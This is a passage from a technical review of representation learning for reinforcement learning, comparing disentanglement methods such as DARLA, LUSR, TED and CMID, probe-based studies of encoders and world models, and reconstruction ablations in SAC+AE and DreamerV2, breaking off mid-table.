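- the same three sets of colours with a sphere in place of the cube
- the real robot

Träuble and colleagues calculated several disentanglement scores for each encoder. DCI (disentanglement, completeness and informativeness) measures whether each latent helps to predict only one factor. MIG (mutual information gap) measures how much more the most informative latent reveals about a factor than the second most informative one, and SAP (separated attribute predictability) makes a similar comparison using prediction accuracy. Modularity measures whether each latent has information about only one factor.

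They also trained probes to predict the factors from the frozen code. They tested some probes on familiar colours and others on colours not seen in the probes' training. Training a reaching policy takes about 1,000 times as much computing as probing, so a probe that predicts transfer would save a lot of work.

These are the rank correlations with reward on the reaching task, for policies trained without the weight penalty:

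| Property of the code | Training colours | Colours new to the policy | Colours new to the encoder too |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCI | 0.34 | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| MIG | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| SAP | 0.38 | 0.24 | −0.07 |
| Modularity | −0.34 | −0.30 | −0.13 |
| Probe accuracy, familiar colours | 0.45 | 0.32 | −0.17 |
| Probe accuracy, colours new to the encoder | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.80 |

No disentanglement score predicted transfer well, but the probe did, as long as its test involved the same kind of change as the policy's test. Most of the probe's predictive power came from the cube's position and rotation, which makes sense because the policy needs both from the code.

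More disentangled codes also tended to be easier for a probe to read. To separate the two properties, Träuble and colleagues predicted each policy's performance from its encoder's probe accuracy on familiar colours, then compared the disentanglement scores with the difference between actual and predicted performance. For colours new to the policy, the correlations with DCI, MIG and SAP fell to between 0.01 and 0.10. The correlation with modularity stayed at −0.28, so codes with higher modularity scores transferred slightly worse. Träuble and colleagues conclude that "disentanglement per se does not seem to be useful" for generalisation in these tasks.

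This adjustment may be too strict. If disentangling a code helps by making the cube's position easier for a small network to read, then adjusting for probe accuracy removes a real benefit. Any such benefit was small, though, since even the highest unadjusted correlation for new colours, 0.24, accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the policies' ranks.

One could also object that an ordinary policy network isn't trained to exploit a disentangled code. The weight penalty was meant to address this by reducing the policy's dependence on unnecessary latents. It improved transfer, but the improvement had no clear link with disentanglement.

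A more serious limitation is that none of the seven settings isolates a new combination of two values already familiar to the policy. The results are strong evidence that disentanglement did little to help these policies cope with a new cube colour, but they provide less evidence about recombination, where DARLA's argument is strongest.

These experiments do suggest another explanation for DARLA's correlation of 0.6 between disentanglement and transfer. Higgins and colleagues' disentanglement score was a transfer test for a classifier, so it was more like the probe in the last row of the table than like DCI or MIG. The correlation may therefore have come from codes that a classifier could still read after a change, whether or not each latent followed one factor.

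### From simulation to the real finger

Many reaching policies transferred surprisingly well to spheres, which no encoder had trained on. Every policy tested got within 5 cm of the sphere on average when it was in the training colours, and almost 70% still did when its colour was also new to the encoder.

Träuble and colleagues then tested 960 reaching policies on the real robot with a red cube and no further training, and many did well. Policies tended to do better on the real robot if they had handled new colours well in simulation, or if their encoders had high probe accuracy on real images. Adding noise to the encoder's training images also helped, and is much simpler than disentangling the code.

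In a harder test, they used probe accuracy on real images to select 50 policies, then tested them with green and blue cubes. About 80% brought the finger within 5 cm of the cube. This supports using probes to select encoders, but 80% isn't the success rate of an average policy. Selecting this way also requires some labelled photographs from the real robot. They recorded successful episodes of pushing on the real robot with various goals and cube colours, but gave no overall success rate.

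All of these policies used pre-trained encoders, so the study can't show how much pre-training helped compared with learning end to end. It does show that disentanglement explains little of the difference between pre-trained VAEs.

### LUSR: removing what differs between domains

A disentangled code still contains the irrelevant factors, and a policy can come to depend on them. *Domain Adaptation In Reinforcement Learning Via Latent Unified State Representation* (Xing, Nagata and colleagues, 2021) removes them. Its method, LUSR, splits the code into one part for features shared by all versions of the environment, called domains, and another for features specific to one domain. The policy receives only the shared part.

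The encoder learns this division through two constraints. First, the decoder must still redraw two images from the same domain correctly after their domain-specific parts are swapped. Those parts therefore can't hold details that vary within a domain, such as the shape of the road ahead. Second, the decoder produces two images by combining one randomly drawn shared part with the domain-specific parts of two different images. When the encoder processes the results, their shared parts must match, so they can't depend on the colour of the grass in a particular domain. Training requires a domain label for each image, but no labels for individual factors.

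Xing and colleagues tested LUSR on altered versions of Car Racing. They collected 100,000 images from each of five versions for the encoder, and trained the policy on only one of them. They also trained agents on the codes of a beta-VAE, following DARLA, and of a plain VAE. These are the average scores, with DARLA at $\beta = 30$:

| Version of the game | LUSR | DARLA | Plain VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
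| Policy's training version | 805 | 851 | 817 |
| New colours, first version | 804 | 835 | 617 |
| New colours, second version | 807 | 819 | 283 |
| New colours and patterns, first version | 803 | −61 | 485 |
| New colours and patterns, second version | 782 | −73 | 224 |
| All of these changes combined, not among the 500,000 images | 679 | −73 | 333 |
| Another background colour, not among the 500,000 images | 801 | 807 | 595 |

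DARLA handled new colours at least as well as LUSR, but failed when the image also contained a new pattern, such as a red blob in a fixed place. Its results depended heavily on $\beta$. With $\beta = 100$, it scored 452 in the first version with new patterns, but only 208 in the second version with new colours. It had scored 819 in that second version with $\beta = 30$.

LUSR does not try to give each factor its own latent, so its success is evidence for discarding irrelevant information, not for disentangling individual factors. Xing and colleagues also measured transfer during policy training and found that it worsened over time for DARLA and the plain VAE but stayed steady for LUSR. This suggests that the DARLA and VAE policies gradually came to rely on domain-specific features in their codes.

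The comparison was still quite favourable to LUSR, because its encoder had trained on images from four of the six target versions and used their domain labels. Xing and colleagues knew what they had changed in the game but did not calculate a disentanglement score. They checked the separation by swapping parts of the code between images and looking at the results.

The LUSR experiments also used CARLA, a more realistic driving simulator. Agents trained in simulated evening light and then drove at noon and in heavy rain. LUSR scored 1,125 in the evening, 1,176 at noon and 1,270 in the rain. The plain VAE fell from 1,114 in the evening to 674 at noon and 846 in the rain, and DARLA fell from 842 to 194 and 188.

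Here DARLA's beta-VAE code transferred much worse than the plain VAE's, the opposite of what Higgins and colleagues found. Xing and colleagues suspect that the pressure to disentangle made DARLA's code lose too much information about these complex images. This is plausible because DARLA scored lower than the plain VAE even in the evening, the condition it was trained in. But they tested only the best of three models for each method, with ten episodes per condition, so the exact scores may not be reliable.

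LUSR also assumes that features specific to one domain do not matter for control. If rain made the road slippery, the agent would need information about the rain, but LUSR would remove that information.

### TED: using the order of observations

DARLA and LUSR both train the encoder before the policy. *Temporal Disentanglement of Representations for Improved Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Dunion, McInroe and colleagues, 2022) introduced TED, which trains the two together using the agent's experience. TED adds a loss to an existing reinforcement-learning algorithm and needs no decoder.

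A classifier receives the codes of two observations and has to decide whether one came directly after the other. Some of the false pairs come from different episodes, which encourages the encoder to represent things that stay fixed within an episode, such as colours. Others come from the same episode but from different times, so the encoder also has to represent things that change, such as positions. If $z_i$ and $z'_i$ are the values of latent $i$ in the two observations, the classifier's output is

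$$y = \sum_i \left( |k_i z_i + k'_i z'_i + b_i| - (m_i z_i + n_i)^2 \right) + c,$$

where all the other letters are learned numbers. No term combines different latents. The classifier therefore does best when it can judge each latent's changes over time on their own, which should favour separating the factors. There are proofs that similar methods recover factors that all behave in one of these two ways, but Dunion and colleagues say that no proof yet covers the mixture found in reinforcement learning.

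Dunion and colleagues tested TED mainly on new colours in simulated control tasks, such as swinging up a pole on a cart. They also tried new levels of two video games, in which both relevant and irrelevant features changed. The agents continued training after each change, so much of the evidence is about how quickly they recovered. In many tasks TED transferred with no further training. In others its score dropped at first but recovered faster than the alternatives did. Dunion and colleagues think the policy may still have put some weight on the colour latents. LUSR avoids this problem by removing those latents.

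The true factors were known in the control tasks, so disentanglement could be measured, though TED did not use the factors as labels. The disentanglement scores do not explain well how quickly the agents recovered. On the cart-and-pole task, adding TED to SVEA, an agent that trains on altered copies of its images, raised the score from 0.53 to 0.64. CURL, which uses a contrastive loss, scored 0.92, and DrQ, another agent trained on altered images, scored 0.86, but both recovered more slowly than SVEA with TED.

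The clearest evidence that structure helps comes from replacing TED's classifier with an ordinary linear one. With the linear classifier, the agent generalised better than it did with no classification loss, but worse than it did with TED. Learning from the order of observations therefore gave part of the benefit, and the form of the classifier gave the rest. The comparison covered only one task. The linear classifier also lacked TED's absolute values and squares, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of treating latents separately.

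### CMID: when factors are correlated

Like DARLA, TED assumes that factors vary independently, so it may put correlated factors, such as an object's size and colour, in the same latent. A year after TED, Dunion and colleagues proposed CMID (conditional mutual information for disentanglement), which allows factors to be correlated.

CMID works on one latent at a time. It keeps that latent's current value but replaces the others with values from another moment when the latent had a similar previous value and the agent had taken a similar action. A discriminator learns to tell these mixed codes from real ones, while the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable. If the encoder succeeds, the other latents add no information about this one once its previous value and the action are known. For instance, if a latent recorded a pole's length a moment ago, knowing the pole's colour adds no information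 about its length now, so colour and length can have separate latents even if long poles are usually blue.

In the experiments, each task had two versions of the object that the agent controlled, which moved differently and so required different policies. Object A was blue in 95% of its episodes, and object B was green in 95% of its episodes. After training, Dunion and colleagues reversed these proportions. The returns with no further training were:

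| Task | SVEA | SVEA with TED | SVEA with CMID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swing up a pole | 233 | 577 | 746 |
| Walk | 461 | 543 | 794 |
| Spin an object with a finger | 634 | 755 | 940 |
| Stand on one leg | 686 | 624 | 826 |

CMID did best on all four tasks. TED also improved on SVEA in three of them, even though TED assumes the factors are independent and these were not.

These figures reflect both learning and transfer. CMID also earned higher returns during training, where the correlation made it hard for SVEA to learn a good policy, so some of CMID's lead existed before the colours changed.

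CMID did worse without conditioning on the past, which supports the idea behind the method. A version that used the true factors as labels also did worse than CMID, which Dunion and colleagues attribute to the added complexity of training with those labels.

*Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning* does not give a disentanglement score, because the standard ones assume independent factors, and it lists the lack of a suitable score as an open problem. Instead, it maps the pixels that affected each latent. With CMID, some latents responded mainly to the pole's length, while SVEA's latents mixed many features. CMID also increased running time by 67%.

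### Are new values harder than new combinations?

CMID's training included every combination of object and colour, so reversing the proportions made rare combinations common without introducing new ones. Dunion and colleagues also tested the pole task with 216 colours that had not appeared in training. CMID averaged 692 on these, compared with 746 after the reversal and 879 when both colours were equally likely for each object. SVEA averaged 220, 233 and 372 in the same three tests. Both methods scored lowest on the new colours, which suggests that these are harder than the reversal, but the difference between 692 and 746 is well within the uncertainty. The colour itself mattered much more, with CMID scoring 834 on the best one and 379 on the worst.

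In Car Racing the order was reversed, and both methods scored lower when familiar changes appeared together than with a new background colour. LUSR scored 679 with the combined changes and 801 with the new colour, and DARLA scored −73 and 807. But the combined version included the patterns on which DARLA had already failed separately, so some familiar changes evidently lower scores more than a new colour does.

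Transfer may depend more on the encoder's training data than on the policy's. In the robot-finger study, policies with higher training rewards tended to do better on colours that the encoder had seen in training but the policy had not. This relationship disappeared when the colours were new to the encoder as well. A policy may learn to ignore an unfamiliar colour, but it cannot correct an encoding that gives the wrong position for the cube.

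The most direct way to test DARLA's explanation would be to make every individual factor value common in the policy's training, withhold some combinations of values, and compare many encoders with known disentanglement scores. None of these studies did all three.

### Factors that the agent controls

*From Pixels to Factors* finds factors by comparing actions with doing nothing, a method it calls action-controllable factorization (ACF). The experiments used three small grid worlds whose true factors were known. For every pair of latent and factor, a small network predicted the factor from the latent. Ideally, each latent predicts its matching factor perfectly, for a score of 1, and gives no information about the others.

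ACF came closer to this than the other methods in all three worlds, but it still fell well short in the hardest one, where the agent has to find a key and open a door. Its scores there averaged 0.57 for matching factors and 0.25 for the strongest unwanted prediction.

The comparison with doing nothing also seems to have contributed less than its central role in the theory suggests. Without the loss for that comparison, the matching score in the door world fell only to 0.51, a drop within the variation between training runs. Removing a contrastive loss for predicting the next code lowered the score to 0.20.

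Relying on control risks missing factors that the agent needs to know but can't change. For example, the agent needs to know where the door is but can't move it, and ACF did not recover the door's vertical coordinate. DMS, a VAE-based method that also looks for sparse relationships between factors, partly recovered it.

The evaluation measured how well ACF recovered factors. It did not train policies for reward or change the environments after training, so it is not evidence about transfer.

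### Newer attempts in 2026

Recent methods tend to separate broad groups of features instead of individual factors. In *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) divide each code into content and style, much as LUSR does, but without domain labels. They make an altered copy of each image and train the content to be the same for both. The copy's content and the original's style must reconstruct the original's code, and the content and the agent's action must predict the next content. The policy receives only the content.

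Wang and colleagues report better transfer to new visual conditions than earlier methods on standard control and robot tasks. They add the prediction loss because content can include irrelevant things, such as the agent's shadow. It is not clear that the loss would remove a shadow, because a shadow moves with the agent, so the agent's actions help to predict it too.

*GDLAM* (2026) applies disentanglement to learned codes for robot actions. It reports much higher disentanglement scores than other methods on held-out robot recordings. Given the robot-finger results, higher scores alone are a weak reason to expect better transfer.

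In *CausalDreamer*, Jha, Lukas and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing structure alone. They start from a large pre-trained world model with a frozen encoder and re-encode the encoder's output into four groups of features, based on whether the features respond to actions and whether they help predict reward. They then fine-tune the world model to predict the new code, and an agent uses the resulting model to plan its actions.

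On a scale from 0 for random actions to 1 for an expert, the new model scored 0.199 on ten training tasks, while the original scored 0.175. On six changed versions of those tasks, the new model scored 0.307 and the original scored 0.246. Two versions had new backgrounds, one had a new object, and three had new maze layouts. In four entirely new environments, neither model did meaningfully better than random.

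Because fine-tuning might help by itself, Jha and colleagues also fine-tuned the original model for the same number of steps without the four groups. Results varied by task. CausalDreamer scored 0.237 against the control's 0.108 when turning an object with a finger, but 0.569 against 0.721 in one of the mazes. Each score comes from only 20 episodes, so differences on single tasks are not very reliable.

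When only the background changed, most of the resulting change in the code was outside the two groups meant for reward. But the part of the world model that predicts reward during planning has access to all four groups, so the background can still affect the planner even when the encoder has separated it correctly.

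## Probing studies: which state variables can be read from the code

In the robot-finger study, a probe's accuracy predicted transfer better than any disentanglement score. Probes can also help show whether an object missing from a decoder's picture is missing from the code too.

### How a probe works

Researchers train the encoder and freeze it, so that the test cannot change the code. They then run a game or simulator whose true state they know, and record the latent code $z$ together with a state variable $s$, such as the ball's horizontal position. For each variable they train a small predictor that outputs an estimate $\hat{s}$ from $z$, and they score it on held-out data. A common score is

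$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (s - \hat{s})^2}{\sum (s - \bar{s})^2},$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the variable's average. A perfect probe scores 1, always guessing the average scores 0, and a probe that does worse than that has a negative score.

A linear probe predicts a state variable from a fixed weighted sum of the latents. A nonlinear probe is usually a small neural network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Suppose a code stores the direction $\theta$ in which a car is facing as two latents, $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$. If all directions are equally common, the best linear probe for $\theta$ has an $R^2$ of only $6/\pi^2 \approx 0.61$, while an MLP can get close to 1. The MLP tests whether the code contains the direction, and the linear probe tests whether a very simple policy could use it. Ha and Schmidhuber's controller was linear, while DARLA's DQN agent had two hidden layers that could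 have computed the angle.

Linear and MLP probes can give very different errors on the same code. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (*LeWorldModel*, 2026) probed world models on Push-T, a task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target. For DINO-WM, which uses a frozen image encoder trained on photographs, the squared error for the agent's location was 1.888 with a linear probe and 0.003 with an MLP. For their own model, LeWM, which learns by latent prediction, the errors were 0.052 and 0.004. The linear probe alone would suggest that DINO-WM recorded the agent's location poorly. The two probes can also rank models differently. *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) reports that the block's angle could be read better from LeWM's code than from its own model's code with a linear probe, but worse with an MLP.

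### Small objects in Atari games

Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, read the true state of each game from the memory of the Atari 2600 console. The console has only 128 bytes of memory, where games store values such as positions and scores. Anand and colleagues used commented versions of the games' code to work out what the bytes meant in 22 games, which gave them about 300 labelled variables.

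Each encoder had 256 latents and was frozen after training on frames from random play. For each variable, a linear classifier was trained on 35,000 frames and tested on 10,000 others. It had to pick the byte's exact value out of 256 possibilities. Its F1 score is 1 for perfect predictions and falls both when the classifier predicts a value wrongly and when it misses one.

They compared a VAE with three other methods. Pixel prediction draws the next frame. CPC (contrastive predictive coding) uses a contrastive loss to match the current code with a later one. ST-DIM (spatiotemporal deep infomax), which Anand and colleagues introduced, also matches small patches of neighbouring frames. For comparison, they included an untrained network and one trained on the labels themselves. These are the average F1 scores:

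| Variables | Most common value | Untrained | VAE | Pixel prediction | CPC | ST-DIM | Trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small objects' positions | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Agent's position | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Other positions | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Score, clock, lives | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
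| Miscellaneous | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

The VAE's code was no better than an untrained network's for small objects, such as balls and missiles. Anand and colleagues attribute this to how few pixels these objects cover.

Small objects were hard for every method, including the network trained on labels. Relative to that network's score, the VAE reached 27% on small objects, 40% on the agent's position and 59% on scores and clocks, while ST-DIM reached 77%, 72% and 96%. The VAE did worst on small objects but also did badly on larger things. In Pong it scored 0.09, slightly below the 0.10 from always guessing the most common value, as one would expect if all its latents had collapsed.

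Generating pixels can't fully explain the VAE's low scores, because pixel prediction also generates them and did much better. A low F1 score also doesn't prove that the ball was missing from the code, because the test counted a position estimate as wrong if it was one pixel off, and a linear classifier could miss a position stored in a more complicated way.

An unsupervised method can be more accurate than a supervised network trained on the labels. In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Partially Observable Atari Games* (2023), an improved version of ST-DIM averaged about 66% accuracy when the agent could not observe the full state, while the supervised network averaged about 38%.

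Contrastive methods had a different weakness, which was clearest in Boxing, where the on-screen clock is enough to tell one frame from another. CPC's code gave an F1 of 0.79 for the clock but only 0.19 for the player's horizontal position, while pixel prediction scored 0.27 for the clock and 0.54 for the player. ST-DIM scored 0.92 and 0.56, but only 0.81 and 0.13 without its patches. Matching patches helps because the clock appears in only a few of them, so the encoder has to use other features to match the rest.

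### Image error, state error and reward together

Anand and colleagues did not train agents on these codes. Ortiz, Dedieu and colleagues (2024), in *DMC-VB*, measured how well several codes supported a policy, as well as how accurately decoders could recover the image and the true state from them. They used three simulated bodies, a two-legged walker, a cheetah and a humanoid, under three conditions:

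- no distractors
- static distractors: a still picture as background, a randomly placed camera and a varying body colour
- dynamic distractors: a video background, a moving camera and a varying body colour

The encoder compressed three consecutive frames into 64 latents. Ortiz and colleagues trained it in several ways. One was a plain autoencoder, with no KL penalty. Another was inverse dynamics, which predicts the action taken between two observations. They then froze the encoder and trained a policy to copy an expert's actions. They compared these agents with behavioural cloning, which trains the encoder and policy together to copy the expert. The average rewards over 30 episodes, with new distractors of the same kinds, were:

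| Body and distractors | Autoencoder | Inverse dynamics | Behavioural cloning | Cloning from the true state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, none | 932 | 947 | 948 | 960 |
| Walker, static | 529 | 924 | 932 | 960 |
| Walker, dynamic | 294 | 883 | 913 | 960 |
| Cheetah, none | 543 | 824 | 861 | 890 |
| Cheetah, static | 194 | 447 | 493 | 890 |
| Cheetah, dynamic | 228 | 250 | 329 | 890 |
| Humanoid, none | 57 | 428 | 587 | 780 |
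| Humanoid, static | 14 | 74 | 103 | 780 |
| Humanoid, dynamic | 13 | 61 | 82 | 780 |

To find out what the codes contained, Ortiz and colleagues froze each encoder and trained a decoder to reconstruct the image from its code and an MLP to predict the state. The autoencoder's code gave the most accurate images. With distractors present, the codes from inverse dynamics and behavioural cloning gave the least accurate images but the most accurate state predictions. Images decoded from these two codes left out the background objects and the body's colour.

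Here the image decoder probes for irrelevant details, which most probing studies don't test for. Echchahed and Castro point out that too much information can slow down learning, so such details can do harm even when the code also holds everything the agent needs.

The walker results fit the idea that distractors crowd out the state. The autoencoder did almost as well as the other methods on a plain background but lost two-thirds of its reward with dynamic distractors. Distractors don't explain its score of 57 on the humanoid, though, because that test had none. The cheetah results are also less clear, because inverse dynamics barely beat the autoencoder with dynamic distractors.

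The other methods also had the recorded actions, which the autoencoder lacked. But having actions was not enough alone. A model that used them to predict the next latent code had the highest state error of all, and its policy scored only 59 on the walker without distractors.

One result suggests that an encoder with low state error may still be a poor basis for control. Ortiz and colleagues also trained an encoder directly to predict the true state. On the humanoid without distractors, a policy using this encoder scored 116, compared with 587 for behavioural cloning. They suggest that some parts of the state, such as velocities, are hard to predict from images. The humanoid's state has 67 numbers, so the average error could be low even if the few that matter most for balance were wrong.

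### World models in 2026

In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) probed two image-generating world models, IRIS and DIAMOND, on the games Breakout and Pong. In Breakout, the best linear probes for the ball's horizontal position reached an $R^2$ of 0.85 for IRIS and 0.81 for DIAMOND, and MLP probes reached 0.91 for both. The vertical position was harder to read, with an $R^2$ of 0.57 to 0.63. In Pong, linear probes read the ball's position with an $R^2$ of at least 0.95. A model trained to produce images can therefore represent a small ball quite well, although the VAE in Anand and colleagues' study did not.

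Zhang also ran the linear probes on raw pixels. These pixel probes failed to predict the ball's horizontal position, with an $R^2$ of −1.31, so the models had made that information easier to read. But the pixel probes scored above 0.99 for the paddle and the game score, so the equally high scores from the models' codes on those two variables are no evidence that the models had learned anything about them.

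Velocity is harder to read than position in world models too. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) used three simple control tasks to probe DreamerV3, LeWM and TD-MPC2 (a decoder-free model trained partly on reward). MLP probes usually read positions with errors of 0 to 7%, relative to a probe trained on shuffled labels. Velocity errors were 3 to 22%, and were much larger for models trained on images than for models given the true state.

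### Readable variables that do not help

A variable can be easy to read and still be only a minor part of the code. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, showed this in a simulation where two hidden variables determined a neural network's inputs. A linear probe could read both variables almost perfectly from an untrained network once the network was about 100 units wide. With that many random features, some weighted sum of them will match almost any smooth target.

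They then reversed the probe, predicting the network's features from the two variables. At a width of 1,024, this gave an $R^2$ of about 0.2 for the untrained network, so about 80% of the variation in its features had no linear relation to either variable. A network trained to output the variables, with a penalty on large weights, scored 0.99, although the ordinary probe did not distinguish it from the untrained network.

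A variable that a probe reads accurately can still have little effect on an agent that compares codes by distance. Suppose one latent holds a block's position but varies by only 0.01, while another holds the lighting and varies by 10. A linear probe can put a large weight on the first latent and read the position perfectly, but a planner that chooses actions to bring the code close to the goal's code would respond almost entirely to the lighting.

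Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, found a similar gap in four versions of LeWM on Push-T. Across versions, probe scores for the state and for actions differed by at most 0.03 in $R^2$, but success rates ranged from 49.3% to 92.7%. They also ranked random plans by distance to the goal in the code and by real outcome. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.28 for the original LeWM and 0.41 for the most successful version. Another version had a correlation of 0.42 but succeeded only 64% of the time, so this measure doesn't fully explain success either.

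A world model can also have a good code for the current state but make bad predictions from it. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider showed this in an artificial case, a pole-balancing task in which the code was the true state. When they added noise to the model's predictions, the agent's reward fell, but the probes still scored a perfect 1. Something similar may happen in Pong, where Zhang's probes read the ball from DIAMOND's code with an $R^2$ of 0.98. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, trained their own DIAMOND agent, which averaged 19.7 points out of a possible 21. A new policy trained entirely inside that agent's frozen world model averaged −9.6 in the real game.

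Researchers can test whether a model uses a variable by changing it in the code and observing the effect. Zhang shifted IRIS's internal state in the direction that the probe used to read the ball's position, and larger shifts changed the model's predictions more. Zhang concludes that the model uses this information. But a shift in almost any direction might have the same effect, and the experiment did not test random directions for comparison. It also measured only how much the predictions changed, not whether the predicted ball moved to the right place.

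A probe can score well on one variable by reading another that is correlated with it. A skilled Breakout player keeps the paddle under the ball, so in recordings of skilled play the paddle's position roughly predicts the ball's. Anand and colleagues based the scores above on random play, which weakens this kind of correlation.

### Unreadable variables and reward probes

Some tasks don't require every variable to be readable. In another of Maes and colleagues' tasks, a robot arm moves a cube to a target position. Their MLP probes read the cube's position from LeWM's code almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.999, but the correlation was only 0.16 for its rotation about the vertical axis. The poor rotation result may hardly matter here, because success depends on where the cube ends up, but it would matter a great deal if the cube had to fit into a slot.

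In *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, GX-Chen and colleagues (2022) avoid having to choose state variables by training linear probes to predict whether the current frame brings a reward, or which action an expert would take. They object that earlier studies probed for state variables without showing that the scores correlated with agents' performance. Across different ways of training an encoder, the reward probe's score correlated with agents' performance on nine Atari games (p < 0.001). Each reward probe took about 10 minutes, so it is a quick way to compare encoders before training any agents.

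A reward probe tests only whether the code predicts the current reward. In Pong, a ball halfway across the screen brings no reward yet, so a code could omit the ball at that point and still predict the reward correctly. The expert-action probe works better in such cases because the right move already depends on where the ball is heading, but it requires an expert to copy.

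## Ablations on ordinary benchmarks: how much reconstruction helps

Reward can be a useful test of a finished encoder but a poor signal for training one. If reward is rare, an encoder trained on reward alone has almost nothing to learn from until the agent first succeeds. Reconstruction provides a training signal from the first frame. It also doesn't require a task, so researchers can train an encoder before choosing a task and then use the same features for several.

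Echchahed and Castro write that an extra prediction task, such as reconstruction, can reduce overfitting, but warn that no theory guarantees it will help the agent earn reward. Researchers therefore test reconstruction with ablations, in which they remove one part of an agent's training and measure the change in its score.

### SAC+AE and the gap between pixels and states

Yarats, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images*, first measured how much an agent loses by learning from images. They used soft actor-critic (SAC), which trains an actor to choose actions and a critic to estimate the return of each action. Both learn from stored experience, including experience from older versions of the policy. One SAC agent received images and another received the true state, such as joint angles and velocities. The table also shows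 PlaNet, a forerunner of Dreamer, and SLAC, which combines SAC with a learned model of the environment. Both of these reconstruct images during training. The tasks come from the DeepMind Control Suite, where the maximum score is 1,000:

| Task | SAC from images | PlaNet | SLAC | SAC from the true state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spin an object with a finger | 645 | 659 | 900 | 945 |
| Walk | 33 | 949 | 864 | 974 |
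| Catch a ball in a cup | 593 | 861 | 932 | 981 |
| Swing up a pole | 758 | 802 | – | 860 |
| Reach a target | 121 | 949 | – | 953 |
| Run as a cheetah | 366 | 701 | 830 | 836 |

Learning from images, SAC scored 33 on the walking task and PlaNet scored 949. The images evidently contained enough information for the task, but SAC did not learn to extract it from reward alone.

Yarats and colleagues then tried to close the gap with a beta-VAE. They trained it on images from random play and froze it, then alternated between training SAC on its codes for $N$ steps and updating the beta-VAE on newly collected images. No reward signal reached the encoder. The agents did better when the encoder was updated more often, and worst when it was never updated after the first stage, as in DARLA. This is probably because random play seldom shows a walker upright, so the encoder was trained on few of the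 images that a good policy produces. Even with an update at every step, the agent performed worse than SAC trained on the true state.

Yarats and colleagues next let SAC's own losses train the encoder together with the beta-VAE's loss. This made training unstable, and the agent did worse than the one whose encoder was trained without reward. They traced the problem to two causes.

One was the noise that a beta-VAE adds to its code. The critic learns by minimising

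$$\left(Q(z_t,a_t) - r_t - \gamma \bar{V}(z_{t+1})\right)^2,$$

where $Q$ is the critic's estimate for the current action and $\bar{V}$ is an estimate of the return from the next step onwards, computed with a slowly updated copy of the critic. The critic therefore trains on targets that depend on its own estimates, and noise in the code disturbs both sides of the comparison. Lowering $\beta$ made training more stable and raised the scores.

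The other cause was that the actor shared the encoder's convolutional layers with the critic, so each update to the actor also changed the critic used to evaluate it. Scores improved considerably when Yarats and colleagues stopped the actor's loss from changing those layers. The encoder could still learn about the task from the critic, which has to represent whatever affects return.

Their final agent, SAC+AE, uses an ordinary autoencoder with no noise. It compresses three stacked colour frames, or 63,504 numbers, into 50 latents, and minimises the reconstruction error plus two small penalties:

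$$\lambda_z \lVert z \rVert^2 + \lambda_\theta \lVert \theta \rVert^2.$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the decoder's weights, $\lambda_z$ is $10^{-6}$ and $\lambda_\theta$ is $10^{-7}$. The critic's loss also trains the encoder, but the actor's loss does not. SAC+AE's learning curves were far above those of SAC trained from images and matched those of PlaNet and SLAC, although SAC+AE has no world model.

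Yarats and colleagues attribute the beta-VAE's failure to its noise, but their experiments don't rule out loss of information as a cause. Lowering $\beta$ reduces the noise and also lets the code hold more information. SAC+AE's penalties are so small that they barely limit this information, so it may have done better partly because it kept details that a beta-VAE would drop.

### What the SAC+AE encoder learned

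Yarats and colleagues trained SAC+AE and SAC without reconstruction on the cheetah task from images, then froze the encoders and used linear probes to predict the cheetah's 8 position and 9 velocity variables. The probes recovered these variables well from SAC+AE's code and much less well from SAC's.

They also tested whether the encoder would help on other tasks. They trained SAC+AE to walk, then gave its encoder to new agents that had to stand or run and did no reconstruction of their own. These agents learned much better than agents that started from scratch. This supports the claim that the features are reusable, but only for very similar tasks. All three tasks have the same body and scenery, and the encoder had already learned from the reward for walking.

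If the aim is a code that contains the state, the encoder can be trained to predict the state directly. Yarats and colleagues did this by replacing the image decoder with a network that predicted the true state. It helped less than they expected and made the agent worse at catching the ball in the cup. They suspect that a few state variables give too little feedback to train a large image encoder. Ortiz and colleagues also trained an encoder on the true state, and it was a poor basis for controlling a humanoid.

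Yarats and colleagues saved all the experience that one SAC+AE agent had collected, then trained two new agents on it, one from images and one from the true state. The image agent did better. They suggest that the data suited this agent because another agent that learned from images had collected it. Scores from ordinary training thus reflect both how good an agent's code is and what experience it gathers, which changes how to read the gap in the table.

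### Cutting off one signal in Dreamer

In SAC+AE, reconstruction supplements a critic. Dreamer trains its encoder inside a world model, where researchers can cut off the image signal or the reward signal separately. They do this by stopping the gradients, the quantities used to update a network's weights, from either the decoder or the reward predictor before they reach the encoder. Both the decoder and the reward predictor keep learning, but one of them no longer affects the code.

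Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues ran this test with DreamerV2 on 55 Atari games in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020). They scored each game on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 matches a professional player, and took the median. They also scored each game as a share of the human world record, capped at 1, and took the mean.

| Version of DreamerV2 | Median, relative to a professional | Mean share of the world record | Games better / worse / tied |
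|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1.64 | 0.25 | – |
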